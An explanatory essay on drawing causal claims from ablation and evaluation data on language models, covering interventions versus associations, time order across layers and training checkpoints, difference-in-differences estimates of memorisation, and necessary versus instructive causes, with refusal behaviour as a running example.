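# Causal claims from ablation and evaluation data: time order, intervention and necessary preconditions

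## Ablations, evaluations and the causal claims made from them

In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise one part of an AI system, or one ingredient of its training, and measure what changes. An evaluation measures how well an AI system performs or how often it behaves in a certain way, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Researchers use both to support causal claims.

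One such claim might run: "this component produces the refusals." A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Suppose a team has found some part of a model, switched it off, and seen the model answer requests that it used to decline. The claim sounds like a plain report of that finding, but it could mean any of these:

- The component is active when the model refuses and quiet when it complies, so its activity predicts refusals.
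- Switching it off makes refusals rarer, on average, over some set of prompts.
- Switching it on makes the model refuse requests that it would otherwise have answered.
- On one particular prompt, the model refused because of this component and would have complied without it.
- The component is the only route to a refusal.
- The component decides whether the model refuses or complies, and is more than a precondition that has to be in working order before any refusal can come out.

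The team's experiment directly tests only the second reading. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers in interpretability, the study of the insides of AI models, often present evidence for a weaker reading as though it established a stronger one. The phrase "the refusals" also needs care, because an ablation may affect some kinds of refusal more than others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ablation that nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds but left a good share of those given for other reasons, such as an incomplete request.

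### What researchers remove

A neural network is an arithmetic function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is computed in layers. If a(0) is the input, layer l computes a(l) = f_l(a(l−1)), and the last layer gives the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The intermediate values, called activations, vary with the prompt, while the parameters are fixed after training.

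Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, while the model processes the end of "Mary gave a book to", a head can bring forward information from the position of "Mary".

A training run starts from random parameters, feeds the network batches of data, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Developers of chat models then add shorter stages that teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in this process so that researchers can go back to it later.

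"Ablation" refers to three different operations. In one, the experimenter overwrites some of a trained model's activations while it processes a prompt, for instance with zeros, and every later layer computes on the altered numbers. The rest of the network was trained with the overwritten part intact.

A training ablation leaves out an ingredient, such as a set of documents, a training stage or an architectural feature, and trains the network again. The new network never had the ingredient and could learn to compensate for its absence during training. Ablating a component of an already trained network can therefore give a different result from a training ablation of what looks like the same component, and both results can be correct.

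The third operation is editing written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a researcher can delete or rewrite one of these steps and let the model continue from the edited text. Because the model takes that text as input, the edit changes the input without directly altering anything inside the network.

Researchers often compare the evaluation scores of finished models that differ in size, data, developer and much else, and infer a cause from the pattern without having removed anything.

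### An effect is a difference between two outcomes

Statistics has a definition of a causal effect that fits all of these cases. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace it to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923. Let X be 1 if a unit gets the treatment and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the outcome. The unit may be a person, a prompt or a training run. Each unit i has two potential outcomes: Y_i(1), the value Y would take with the treatment, and Y_i(0), the value it would take without. The effect on that unit is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Since a person either takes the drug or does not, one of the two values always stays unseen, and researchers usually settle for the average effect over a population:

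E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]

E stands for the average. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X=1) stands for an intervention in which something outside the system sets X to 1, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. For example, a small system might be written as Z = f(noise), X = g(Z, noise), Y = h(X, Z, noise). The intervention replaces the second equation with X = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to neural networks, where a "hard" intervention substitutes a constant for the function that computes a variable. Setting an attention head's output to zero is a hard intervention.

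Without an intervention, a researcher can compute E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0], which compares the units that happened to have X = 1 with those that happened not to. This can be far from the difference an intervention would give. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work anyway, so graduates of the programme would do better than others even if it taught them nothing.

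The same thing can happen inside a model. In this invented example, a researcher observes one component on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, without intervening on it.

| Prompts | Component | Number of prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | active | 400 | 85% |
| Harmful | inactive | 100 | 95% |
| Harmless | active | 100 | 5% |
| Harmless | inactive | 400 | 15% |

The model refuses 345 of 500 prompts (69%) when the component is active and 155 of 500 (31%) when it is inactive, an association of plus 38 percentage points. Within both the harmful and the harmless prompts, though, refusals are less common when the component is active. If the researcher forced the component on for every prompt, the refusal rate would be 45% (half of 85% plus half of 5%). If the researcher forced it off, the rate would be 55%. The component's average effect is therefore minus 10 points, and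 it would be wrong to infer from the positive association that the component drives refusals.

Harmfulness is the confounder here, a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Statisticians call the reversal the Yule–Simpson paradox, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, takes it up in its first chapter. The cure in this case is to compare like with like inside each class of prompt and then average over the classes:

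E_Z { E[Y | X=1, Z] − E[Y | X=0, Z] }

Here Z is the class, and the outer average weights each class by its share of all the prompts. The raw association is misleading because it compares active cases, 80% of which are harmful, with inactive cases, 20% of which are harmful.

The formula is right only if harmfulness is the only confounder, which can't be checked from the table. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, works through the same arrangement of three variables and concludes that its assumptions have no testable implications, so the answer depends entirely on them. If the topic of the prompt also affected both the component and the refusals, the formula would still give an answer, but it would be wrong. Overwriting the component's activation avoids this problem because the prompt then no longer determines whether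 the component is on.

The estimand is the quantity that would answer the causal question, in this case the average effect of the component on refusals over these prompts. (Pearl uses the word to mean the formula for computing that answer from the data.) Identification means showing that the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for the estimand. Joshi and colleagues describe a case where identification fails, in which a layer's activations predict refusal accurately but nobody has intervened on the layer. The data fit two explanations, since the layer may influence refusal, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the layer's activations and refusal.

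A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect, and whether a variable counts as one depends on the question. The component in the table is a mediator when the question is how *harmful wording* affects refusals. If nothing else confounds the comparison, harmful wording raises the refusal rate by 74 points, from 13% to 87%. With the component held fixed, on or off, it would raise the rate by 80 points. The difference of minus 6 points is the effect through the component, because harmful wording switches the component on more often and the component slightly suppresses refusals. A researcher who compares prompts at a fixed state of the component therefore gets the effect that bypasses it, which is a different estimand from the total effect.

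### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or what seeing X reveals about Y. The second is intervention, or what would happen to Y if someone set X. The third is counterfactual, or what Y would have been in a past case if X had been different. Information from a lower level is not enough on its own to answer a question from a higher one. In Pearl's example, past sales figures do not show what doubling the price would do, because customers would react to the new price.

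Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example at all three levels. At the level of association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused and checks whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal", since the model may not use that information.

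To intervene, the researcher replaces the activations at the layer with chosen values, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the refusal rate with the baseline. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, because other paths through the model may also produce refusals. It also does not show that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse.

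When a jailbreak has worked on a particular prompt, the counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that pass through the network, and extending it to other prompts requires an additional account of how the system works.

The difference between interventional and counterfactual effects is easy to miss, and Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a borrowed example. A woman will win $10,000 if she calls a coin toss correctly. She calls heads and loses. The interventional effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero, because either call wins half the time. But given that she called heads and lost, the counterfactual effect is $10,000, because tails would have won.

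Ablations have the same gap. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of prompts with a component on, and half with it off. The component may do nothing, or it may flip every response, turning refusals into answers and answers into refusals. The two averages would be the same either way. In a trial on people, randomising cannot distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues make this point about quantities such as the probability of necessity, P(Y(0)=0 | X=1, Y=1), the chance that a unit with both the cause and the outcome would have lacked the outcome without the cause. It depends on the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes, and nobody observes both in the same person.

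Researchers can observe both potential outcomes for a frozen network, which they can't do for a patient. They run the same prompt with and without overwriting the component, and keep any random draws the same. Geiger and colleagues treat the network as a deterministic causal model and stress that researchers can measure and manipulate its smallest parts with perfect precision, which nobody can do with brains or economies.

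Joshi and colleagues are stricter. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in". They say a proper answer takes three steps: inferring from the observed run the background factors that produced it, changing layer 5, and computing the new output with those factors held fixed. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, performs only the middle step, so they class its results as interventional rather than counterfactual. They leave open when the two kinds of result coincide.

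This seems too strict for raw activations, because once the prompt, the parameters and the random draws are fixed, there is no background left to infer. The strictness is useful when a claim names a concept. A second run can show that the model would have answered had these activations been different. Concluding that it would have answered had it not classed the request as dangerous also requires an argument that these activations carry that classification and nothing else.

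### What every design assumes

Ablations and evaluations of every kind rest on four assumptions.

The intervention has to be well defined. The observed outcome of a treated unit must equal its potential outcome under treatment, which makes sense only if "treatment" refers to one thing. Wang and colleagues cite the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic failure, because there are many ways of not being obese and they need not be equally good for the heart. "Removing" a component is ambiguous in the same way. An experimenter can set it to zero, to its average value or to its value on another prompt, which are three different treatments. Joshi and colleagues warn that a measured effect may reflect where the replacement came from or how strongly the experimenter applied it.

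One unit's outcome must not depend on another unit's treatment, a problem known as spill-over. Vaccines break this rule because vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours. Separate prompts to a frozen model satisfy it if no memory passes between them, but training examples do not, because all the examples in a run adjust the same parameters. For many questions about training, the unit is therefore the whole run, so a study that compares two runs has only two units, even if each run used millions of documents.

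The treated and untreated groups have to be comparable. Either treatment is assigned at random, or the researcher has measured every confounder and can find treated and untreated units at each of its values. If the component had been active on every harmful prompt, the second row of the table would be empty, and no formula could supply the missing data. An ablation that runs the same prompts with and without a component has comparable groups by construction, but a comparison of two companies' models rarely does.

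Finally, the outcome measure must have room to change, and any change must reflect the behavior being measured. If a model refuses only 1% of harmful requests, its refusal rate can barely fall, so an ablation that leaves the rate unchanged proves little (a floor effect). If an ablation reduces a model to gibberish, the refusal rate falls to zero, and a scoring program that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" will count the broken model as one that has stopped refusing. Reading a sample of the outputs is usually enough to catch this error.

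## What time order can and cannot establish

Researchers who switch off a component know the direction of any effect because they did the switching. Without an intervention, they often have to infer the direction from timing. Causes come before their effects. If X happens before Y, X would have had the same value whatever Y turned out to be, so an association between them cannot be due to Y causing X.

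Time order does not rule out a common cause. Nearly everything a language model learns improves with more training, so a skill that appears at step 5,000 and one that appears at step 50,000 will rise together even if neither affects the other.

The earlier event may also have contributed nothing to the later one. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes selective neurons, single units in a network that respond to one class of output. They seemed a promising way to understand how networks work until experiments showed that they damage performance, and later work explained them as a remnant of early training. They appear before the network's mature performance but do not help produce it.

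### Layers, words, training steps and finished models

Within one pass through a network, the architecture fixes the order of the layers, so changing layer 20 cannot affect layer 5. If the two vary together, layer 5 may affect layer 20, or layer 3 may affect both. Attention heads in the same layer normally run in parallel, so they cannot affect each other during that pass.

When a model generates text, a later layer can affect an earlier one. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per pass, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Layer 20 at the first token of a reply can therefore affect layer 5 at the second. Suppose a component in layer 20 makes the model open with "Sorry", and a component in layer 5 merely responds to apologies in the text. Averaged over whole replies, both components are active in refusals and inactive otherwise. Someone relying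 on layer order would wrongly conclude that the layer 5 component drives the layer 20 component.

Labeling each activation with its token position as well as its layer solves this problem. An activation can affect higher layers at the same position, higher layers at later positions (through attention heads), and every layer at later positions through the token it helped produce. It cannot affect earlier positions, so reverse causation is again impossible. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer also comes first in this order, but the answer may have been determined before the model wrote any of the reasoning.

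Training steps come in a strict order too. Each update starts from the parameters that the last one left behind:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η ∇L(θ_(t−1), B_t)

Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on that step's batch of data, so batch 5,000 cannot affect a checkpoint from step 4,000. Likewise, mechanisms that form late in training cannot have produced induction heads, a type of attention head that forms early. Time order does not establish whether induction heads help to produce the later mechanisms.

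Developers can read the scores of unfinished models and change the training in response. Biderman and colleagues recommend this for models on course to memorise sensitive content, since developers could adjust the data before the memorisation sets in. In such a run, an early score causes a later change in the data. A researcher who sees only the finished models can easily mistake the cause for the effect.

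Suppose developer A's half-trained model solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems, so A adds mathematical text for the rest of the run, and the model finishes at 45%. Developer B's model already solves 55% at the same stage, so B adds nothing, and the model finishes at 60%. If A's model would have reached only 35% without the extra text, the text raised its score by 10 points, even though the text could look harmful because A's finished model scores 15 points lower than B's. The low score led A to add the text, which a dated training log would reveal but a table of final scores would not.

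Scores from finished models don't show which ability developed first, so they can't establish a causal order between abilities. A model's mathematics and coding scores are both measured after training is complete. Testing mathematics on Monday and coding on Tuesday gives only the order of the tests. If the two scores rise together across models, mathematical training may help coding, training on code may help mathematics, or bigger models may simply be better at both. This ambiguity is a standing problem with leaderboards. Release dates don't resolve it because they give only the order of the models.

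### When the order of onset is an artefact

A researcher can use a series of checkpoints to see whether an internal change began before or after a behaviour, but the answer can depend on how each is measured. Suppose a test counts a text as memorised only if the model reproduces 32 tokens in a row without an error. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p³². That is less than 0.1% when p is 80%, 19% when p is 95%, and 72% when p is 99%. If p rises steadily during training, a graded measure such as per-token accuracy shows progress from the beginning, while the pass rate stays near zero for most of training and then rises sharply.

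Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, document this in Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints and training data. They compared texts that the final model could reproduce in the 32-token test with control texts that it could not. In the one-billion-parameter model, the prediction error on texts that occur more than five times in the training data diverged from the error on the controls by step 256 of 143,000. For rarer texts, it diverged by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was the right next token more than 80% of the time, but its success on the strict 32-token test lagged behind.

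All of these measures come from the same output probabilities at the same checkpoint, so none of them can cause another. If one had been the activity of an attention head and another a benchmark score, the lag between them would have looked like a cause followed by its effect.

Small differences can also change the result of a test with a strict threshold. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce the test result for 10–20% of the texts that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, although only a small fraction of the tokens differed. They attribute the mismatches to small numerical differences in hardware and software.

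Measuring both variables on a graded scale makes the comparison fairer, but no analysis can show which change came first if both happened between the same two checkpoints. A better test is to deliberately change when the supposed cause appears. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment that changed when language models develop internal syntactic structure, and so confirmed that this structure causes a later improvement in grammar.

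### No anticipation and parallel trends

Time order does more work when a researcher compares the same text before and after the model trains on it. Call the text the unit and the training on it the treatment, and let the treatment happen at step g. Y_t(g) is the model's score on the text at step t in that case, and Y_t(never) is the score it would have had without the treatment. The no-anticipation assumption says that the treatment changes nothing before it happens:

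Y_t(g) = Y_t(never) for all t < g

The score just before step g can then serve as an untreated baseline. The example below uses invented average log-likelihoods per token, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Zero means perfect prediction, and −3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5% per token.

| Text | Before step g | After step g | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | −3.0 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
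| Untreated | −3.1 | −2.7 | +0.4 |

The treated text improved by 0.8 nats, but some of that improvement would have happened anyway because the model was getting better at text in general. Comparing only the later scores gives a difference of 0.5 nats, which includes the treated text's initial lead of 0.1. The difference-in-differences method removes both errors by subtracting the untreated text's improvement from the treated text's, which leaves an effect of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 nats.

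The subtraction assumes that, without the treatment, the treated text would have gone from −3.0 to −2.6, improving by the same 0.4 as the untreated text. That is the parallel-trends assumption. If G is the step at which a text gets its treatment, and c is any later checkpoint, it reads:

E[Y_c(never) − Y_(g−1)(never) | G = g] = E[Y_c(never) − Y_(g−1)(never) | G = never]

Every term on the right-hand side is observable. On the left, the no-anticipation assumption lets the researcher replace Y_(g−1)(never) with the observed baseline, which leaves Y_c(never), the score the treated text would have had without treatment, as the only unknown. The groups may differ at the start because, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains, the method tolerates selection bias as long as it is the same size in both periods.

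The subtraction can also be used without any time order, but for a different question. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) uses it to test whether switching from text-only to multimodal training reduces grammatical accuracy less in a "looped" model than in a standard one. The models are trained separately, with no before and after, so no assumption is needed to rule out anticipation.

### What breaks the assumptions

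Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* that the no-anticipation assumption, taken literally, only forbids the future to affect the past, which standard causal models already forbid. They argue that researchers are really worried about an earlier plan. In their example, insurers may react to a state's application to expand Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, before the expansion begins. The baseline measurement then already includes a reaction to the plan. If the plan always leads to the treatment, affects later outcomes only through the treatment, and trends would have been parallel without any plan, difference-in-differences gives the true effect minus the plan's effect on the baseline.

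A network has no information about which batch comes next, but its developers do. Suppose they decide to save textbooks for the last phase of training. If leaving textbooks out of the earlier phases lowers the baseline score on textbook passages by 0.1 nats, the estimate is 0.1 nats too high.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose a lightly reworded copy of the treated text had appeared in an earlier batch and had already raised its score from −3.3 to −3.0. The estimate of 0.4 is still right for the exposure at step g, but the effect of having trained on the text in any form is 0.7, because the score ended at −2.2 and would have reached only −2.9 without either exposure. The no-anticipation assumption therefore holds if "never" means never exposed at step g, but fails if it means never trained on the text in any form.

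If the overlapping text comes after step g−1, it breaks parallel trends instead, because it helps the model memorise the treated text but not the untreated text. Partial overlap can be enough to aid memorisation. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines 177 email addresses that models had memorised from data without exact duplicates of them. When the experimenters removed text containing the names in those addresses from the latest stretch of training and repeated that stretch, only 10 of the addresses were still memorised.

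The parallel trends assumption can also fail because the untreated text comes from another source or is harder. It fails if developers picked the treated text because a checkpoint scored badly on it, since part of a bad score is usually due to chance and would have disappeared without treatment. If training on the treated text also improves predictions of the untreated text, this spill-over makes the comparison subtract some of the effect along with the trend.

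The result also depends on the scale. In the example, the untreated text's typical probability per token rises from 4.5% to 6.7%, which is 2.2 percentage points or 0.4 nats of log probability. Applying the same rise to the treated text's 5.0% gives 7.2% in points and 7.4% in nats. The gap is small here, but trends that are parallel on one scale will generally not be parallel on the other.

### Memorisation in language-model training

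*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies difference-in-differences to the Pythia models. It defines memorisation as the causal effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. For texts trained on at step g, it estimates the average of Y_c(g) − Y_c(never) at each later checkpoint c, where Y_c measures how well the model predicts a text if trained on it at step g or never. The study scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints, covering the first pass through the data. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the analysis assumes that the model trained on all the batches in each interval at once.

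Pythia's developers shuffled the training data, which makes parallel trends plausible. If the held-out text comes from the same source, a plain comparison of later scores is already unbiased. Lesci and colleagues prefer difference-in-differences because it still works when the two sets differ somewhat, for instance when only one has had duplicates removed. It is also usually more precise. With n texts whose scores have variance σ², the average score has variance σ²/n, and the average change has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between a text's earlier and later scores. The average change has the smaller variance when ρ exceeds 0.5, which it generally should, because text that is difficult for the model early in training tends to remain so.

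Training on a batch had a stronger immediate effect early in training than late. Larger models retained more of this effect, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained no detectable effect. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many batches was no longer detectable, and the most recent batches had the strongest remaining effect. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the pattern in a 410-million-parameter model.

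Lesci and colleagues also say that the learning rate determines memorisation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Every Pythia model was trained with a learning rate that rose briefly and then declined, so a batch's learning rate depended on its position in the run. Anything else that changes during training could therefore produce the same correlation between learning rate and memorisation.

The effect of data order has better support. An earlier study of Pythia found no such effect, which Lesci and colleagues attribute to differences in metrics and statistics. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) then used data order to test whether one model derives from another. A model assigns higher probability to text it saw late in training. The texts were shuffled randomly before training, so nothing about them could have influenced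 both their position and their probability. One Pythia model's scores correlated clearly with its own training order, while the scores of an independently trained sibling barely correlated with that order.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) intervened on the timing itself. They inserted randomly chosen passages, biographies and test questions into training data, and varied the training phase of the insertions across six models. The models could forget text that appeared only early in training. Random insertion also addresses a confounder in observational studies, where a model may memorise a sentence because it was repeated or because it is simple.

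Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the missing outcome in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, in sets that shared a starting point and data order. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows in a batch with text containing a 194-token passage. Different runs got different passages, and a control run was left unchanged. The runs in each set were bit-for-bit identical until that step, so the no-anticipation assumption held by construction, and the measured difference at step 199 was exactly zero.

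Fifty steps after the insertion, models that had trained on a passage predicted it better than models that had trained on the other passage, by 0.039 nats for the first passage and 0.044 for the second. At the end of training, neither difference was detectable. For the first passage this is good evidence of decay, because the experiment could reliably detect differences of 0.025 nats or more. For the second it could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 nats or more, so it might have missed the effect even if the effect had not shrunk.

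The untouched twin would have been a misleading control here. By the end of training, models with an insertion differed from their twins by 0.052 nats even on a passage they had never seen. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to drift that all the altered runs shared. Comparing two altered runs cancels that drift.

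## Necessary conditions and the causes that decide the outcome

When removing a component makes a behaviour disappear, the experimenter knows which way the effect runs, but not what kind of cause the component is. Cutting the computer's power would also stop a language model from refusing dangerous requests, but electricity does not explain why the model refused one request and answered the next, since the power was on for both. A component inside the network can also be necessary for refusal without explaining which requests the model refuses, and mistaking it for the explanation is much harder to spot.

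### Necessary, sufficient and INUS conditions

X is necessary for Y if Y never occurs without X, and sufficient for Y if Y always occurs when X does. Electricity is necessary for a language model to refuse a request, but not sufficient. An ablation tests necessity, because the experimenter removes X and checks whether Y still occurs. To test sufficiency, the experimenter adds X where it was missing and checks whether Y appears.

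Many ordinary causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two conditions would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

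Mackie calls this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. If A is the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the sprinkler, the full set of ways to get a fire looks like this:

Fire if and only if (A and B and not-C) or (D and E and not-F) or …

Each bracket is a minimal sufficient condition, meaning that its items are sufficient together but would not be if any were missing. When people say that A caused this fire, they usually also imply that the other items in A's bracket were present and that no bracket without A was complete.

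If the stove had also fallen over, removing the short circuit would not have saved the house. Similarly, an ablation can miss a cause when another mechanism would produce the outcome without it, as is often the case in trained networks.

Mackie's definition also allows an INUS condition to be necessary, if it belongs to every set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Oxygen is necessary in this way for ordinary house fires. Removing it prevents all of them, whereas removing short circuits prevents only some, so oxygen would rank first in an ablation study of house fires. But an investigator who reported oxygen as the cause would not have explained to the owners why their house burned.

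Oxygen, flammable material and the short circuit are all INUS conditions, and the definition does not rank one above another, so it does not explain why that report would be useless.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Removing a component usually makes a behaviour less frequent but doesn't eliminate it, so we have to treat necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses two quantities that Pearl had defined earlier. Let X be 1 if the component is working and Y be 1 if the model solves the task. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the component.

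PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the fraction of tasks the model solved with the component that it would have failed without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the fraction of tasks the model failed without the component that it would have solved with it.

Success rates determine these numbers only under two assumptions. Exogeneity means that whether a task is run with the component has nothing to do with how the model would perform on it in either condition. An experimenter who assigns the conditions at random secures this. Monotonicity means that the component never turns a success into a failure. If p1 is the success rate with the component and p0 the rate without it, then:

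PN = (p1 − p0) / p1

PS = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with a component and 5% without it. PN is 0.55/0.60, or 0.92, and PS is 0.55/0.95, or 0.58. Counting 100 tasks shows where the formulas come from:

| Kind of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Solved with or without the component | 5 |
| Solved only with the component | 55 |
| Solved in neither condition | 40 |

Of the 60 tasks solved with the component, 55 depended on it. Of the 95 failed without it, the component would have rescued 55.

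Without monotonicity, the same two success rates fit other tables. In the extreme case, the component makes the model fail all five tasks that it solves without the component. All 60 successes then depend on the component, so PN is 1 and PS is 60/95, or 0.63. Tian and Pearl prove that when monotonicity fails, the formulas give the lowest possible values of PN and PS, and the extreme case gives the highest. The bounds are narrow in this example, but they would be wide if p1 and p0 were close. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) still relies on the same definitions and bounds.

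For a frozen model, researchers can often run every task with and without the intervention and fill in the table by counting the outcomes. They need the formulas when they can see only one outcome per unit, as in most comparisons of training runs.

The formula for PS can give the wrong value when exogeneity fails. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, describes a fire that needs both oxygen and a struck match, where a single coin toss decides whether both are present or neither is. In observational data, there is a fire every time a match is struck and never otherwise, so the formula gives 1. If an experimenter strikes matches at random, half of them start a fire, and with those rates the formula gives 0.5. The true value is 0, because when the coin toss leads to no match, there is no oxygen either, so striking a match would not start a fire.

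Tian and Pearl have a formula for such cases that combines experimental and observational data, provided monotonicity holds:

PS = [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)

Here it gives (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5, which is 0. Two components that are active on exactly the same prompts can behave like the match and the oxygen. Forcing one on where it was off has no effect, because the other is off too.

### Why neither probability identifies a precondition

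Any strict precondition has a PN of 1, because p0 is 0 and (p1 − 0)/p1 is 1 for any p1 above 0. The power supply therefore gets the maximum score for refusals, correct answers and spelling mistakes. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to something more than doubled the risk of harm, which under the same assumptions puts PN above one half. That is a reasonable way to judge whether a particular person would have been harmed anyway, but it doesn't show which of several necessary conditions decided the outcome.

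PS looks more promising. Pearl uses it to explain why people blame a fire on the match and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Striking a match suffices if there is oxygen, so the match's PS is close to the probability that oxygen is present, which is nearly 1. Supplying oxygen suffices only if somebody strikes a match, so the oxygen's PS is close to the probability that somebody does, which is tiny.

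But those numbers reflect how common the two conditions are, since both play the same role in the rule for the fire. Suppose a laboratory strikes a match in 95% of its trials and supplies oxygen in a random half of them. The PS of oxygen is then 0.95 and the PS of the match is 0.5, which reverses the ranking.

Ablation experiments resemble that laboratory. Every trial includes a prompt, a working computer and an otherwise intact model, and the experimenter varies only whether the component is there. If everything else the behaviour needs is nearly always in place, restoring a mere precondition will nearly always restore the behaviour. A high PS in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the component decides the outcome.

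### Permissive and instructive causes

Developmental biologists distinguish instructive causes, which decide which outcome occurs, from permissive causes, which are needed for an outcome to occur but don't decide which one. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat, 2019) gives the example of a signal from the developing eye that instructs the tissue next to it to become a lens. The molecules that hold the tissue together are permissive, since the lens couldn't form without them but they support many other tissues as well. Bourrat also quotes an analogy from a developmental biology textbook, whose reviewers could change its content, while the publisher and printer were needed for it to appear at all.

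Supplying the supposed cause does not always distinguish a necessary condition from a cause that decides the outcome. In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells from one salamander embryo into another, and a second head formed. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells already had the capacity to build a head. The transplant released that capacity, and so decided whether a second head formed, but it did not carry the instructions for building one, although it had first appeared to.

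Whether a cause is instructive therefore depends on the outcome in question. A component might decide whether a language model refuses but not affect whether the refusal is curt or apologetic. It would then be instructive for the choice between refusing and answering, and permissive for the wording.

### Measuring specificity with a radio

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects the distinction with causal specificity, which is partly a matter of how finely somebody can control an effect by adjusting its cause. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turn this into a number, the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the effect:

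I(X̂; Y) = Σ P(x̂) P(y | x̂) log₂ [P(y | x̂) / P(y)]

The sum runs over every setting x and every outcome y. The hat marks an intervention, so a common cause cannot inflate the result. P(x̂) is how often the experimenter chooses each setting, and P(y) is how often each outcome occurs across all settings. The result is the reduction in uncertainty about the effect from learning how X was set, measured in bits. Identifying one of two equally likely outcomes takes one bit, and identifying one of four takes two.

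Woodward's example is a radio with an on–off switch and a tuning dial. If the dial has four equally likely positions, each for a different station, and the radio is always on, knowing the dial's position narrows four possible stations to one, so the dial carries 2 bits. If the dial is fixed at one station and the switch is on half the time, knowing the switch's position distinguishes that station from silence, so the switch carries 1 bit.

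A listener has tuned the radio to the right station and hears it 100% of the time. Ablating the switch, so that no current flows, cuts correct reception to 0%. Ablating the dial by spinning it at random cuts correct reception to 25%, because one position in four is still right. The switch ranks higher, with a loss of 100 points compared with 75 for the dial, even though the dial determines which station plays.

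The switch can also carry as much information about the sound as the dial. Suppose the experimenter varies both controls independently and has the set on half the time. Silence then has probability 1/2 and each station 1/8, so the uncertainty about the sound is 2 bits. Knowing the switch's position leaves an average of 1 bit, since the sound is certain when the set is off and could be any of four stations when it is on. Knowing the dial's position also leaves 1 bit, since the sound is either one known station or silence, so each control carries 1 bit of information.

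More generally, if the set is on for a fraction q of the time and has n equally likely stations, the dial carries q log₂ n bits. The switch carries −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q) bits, regardless of n.

| What the experimenter does (four stations) | Switch | Dial |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the set on and varies the dial | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Fixes the dial and has the set on half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |
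| Varies both, with the set on half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Varies both, with the set on 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Varies both, with the set on 10% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.2 bits |

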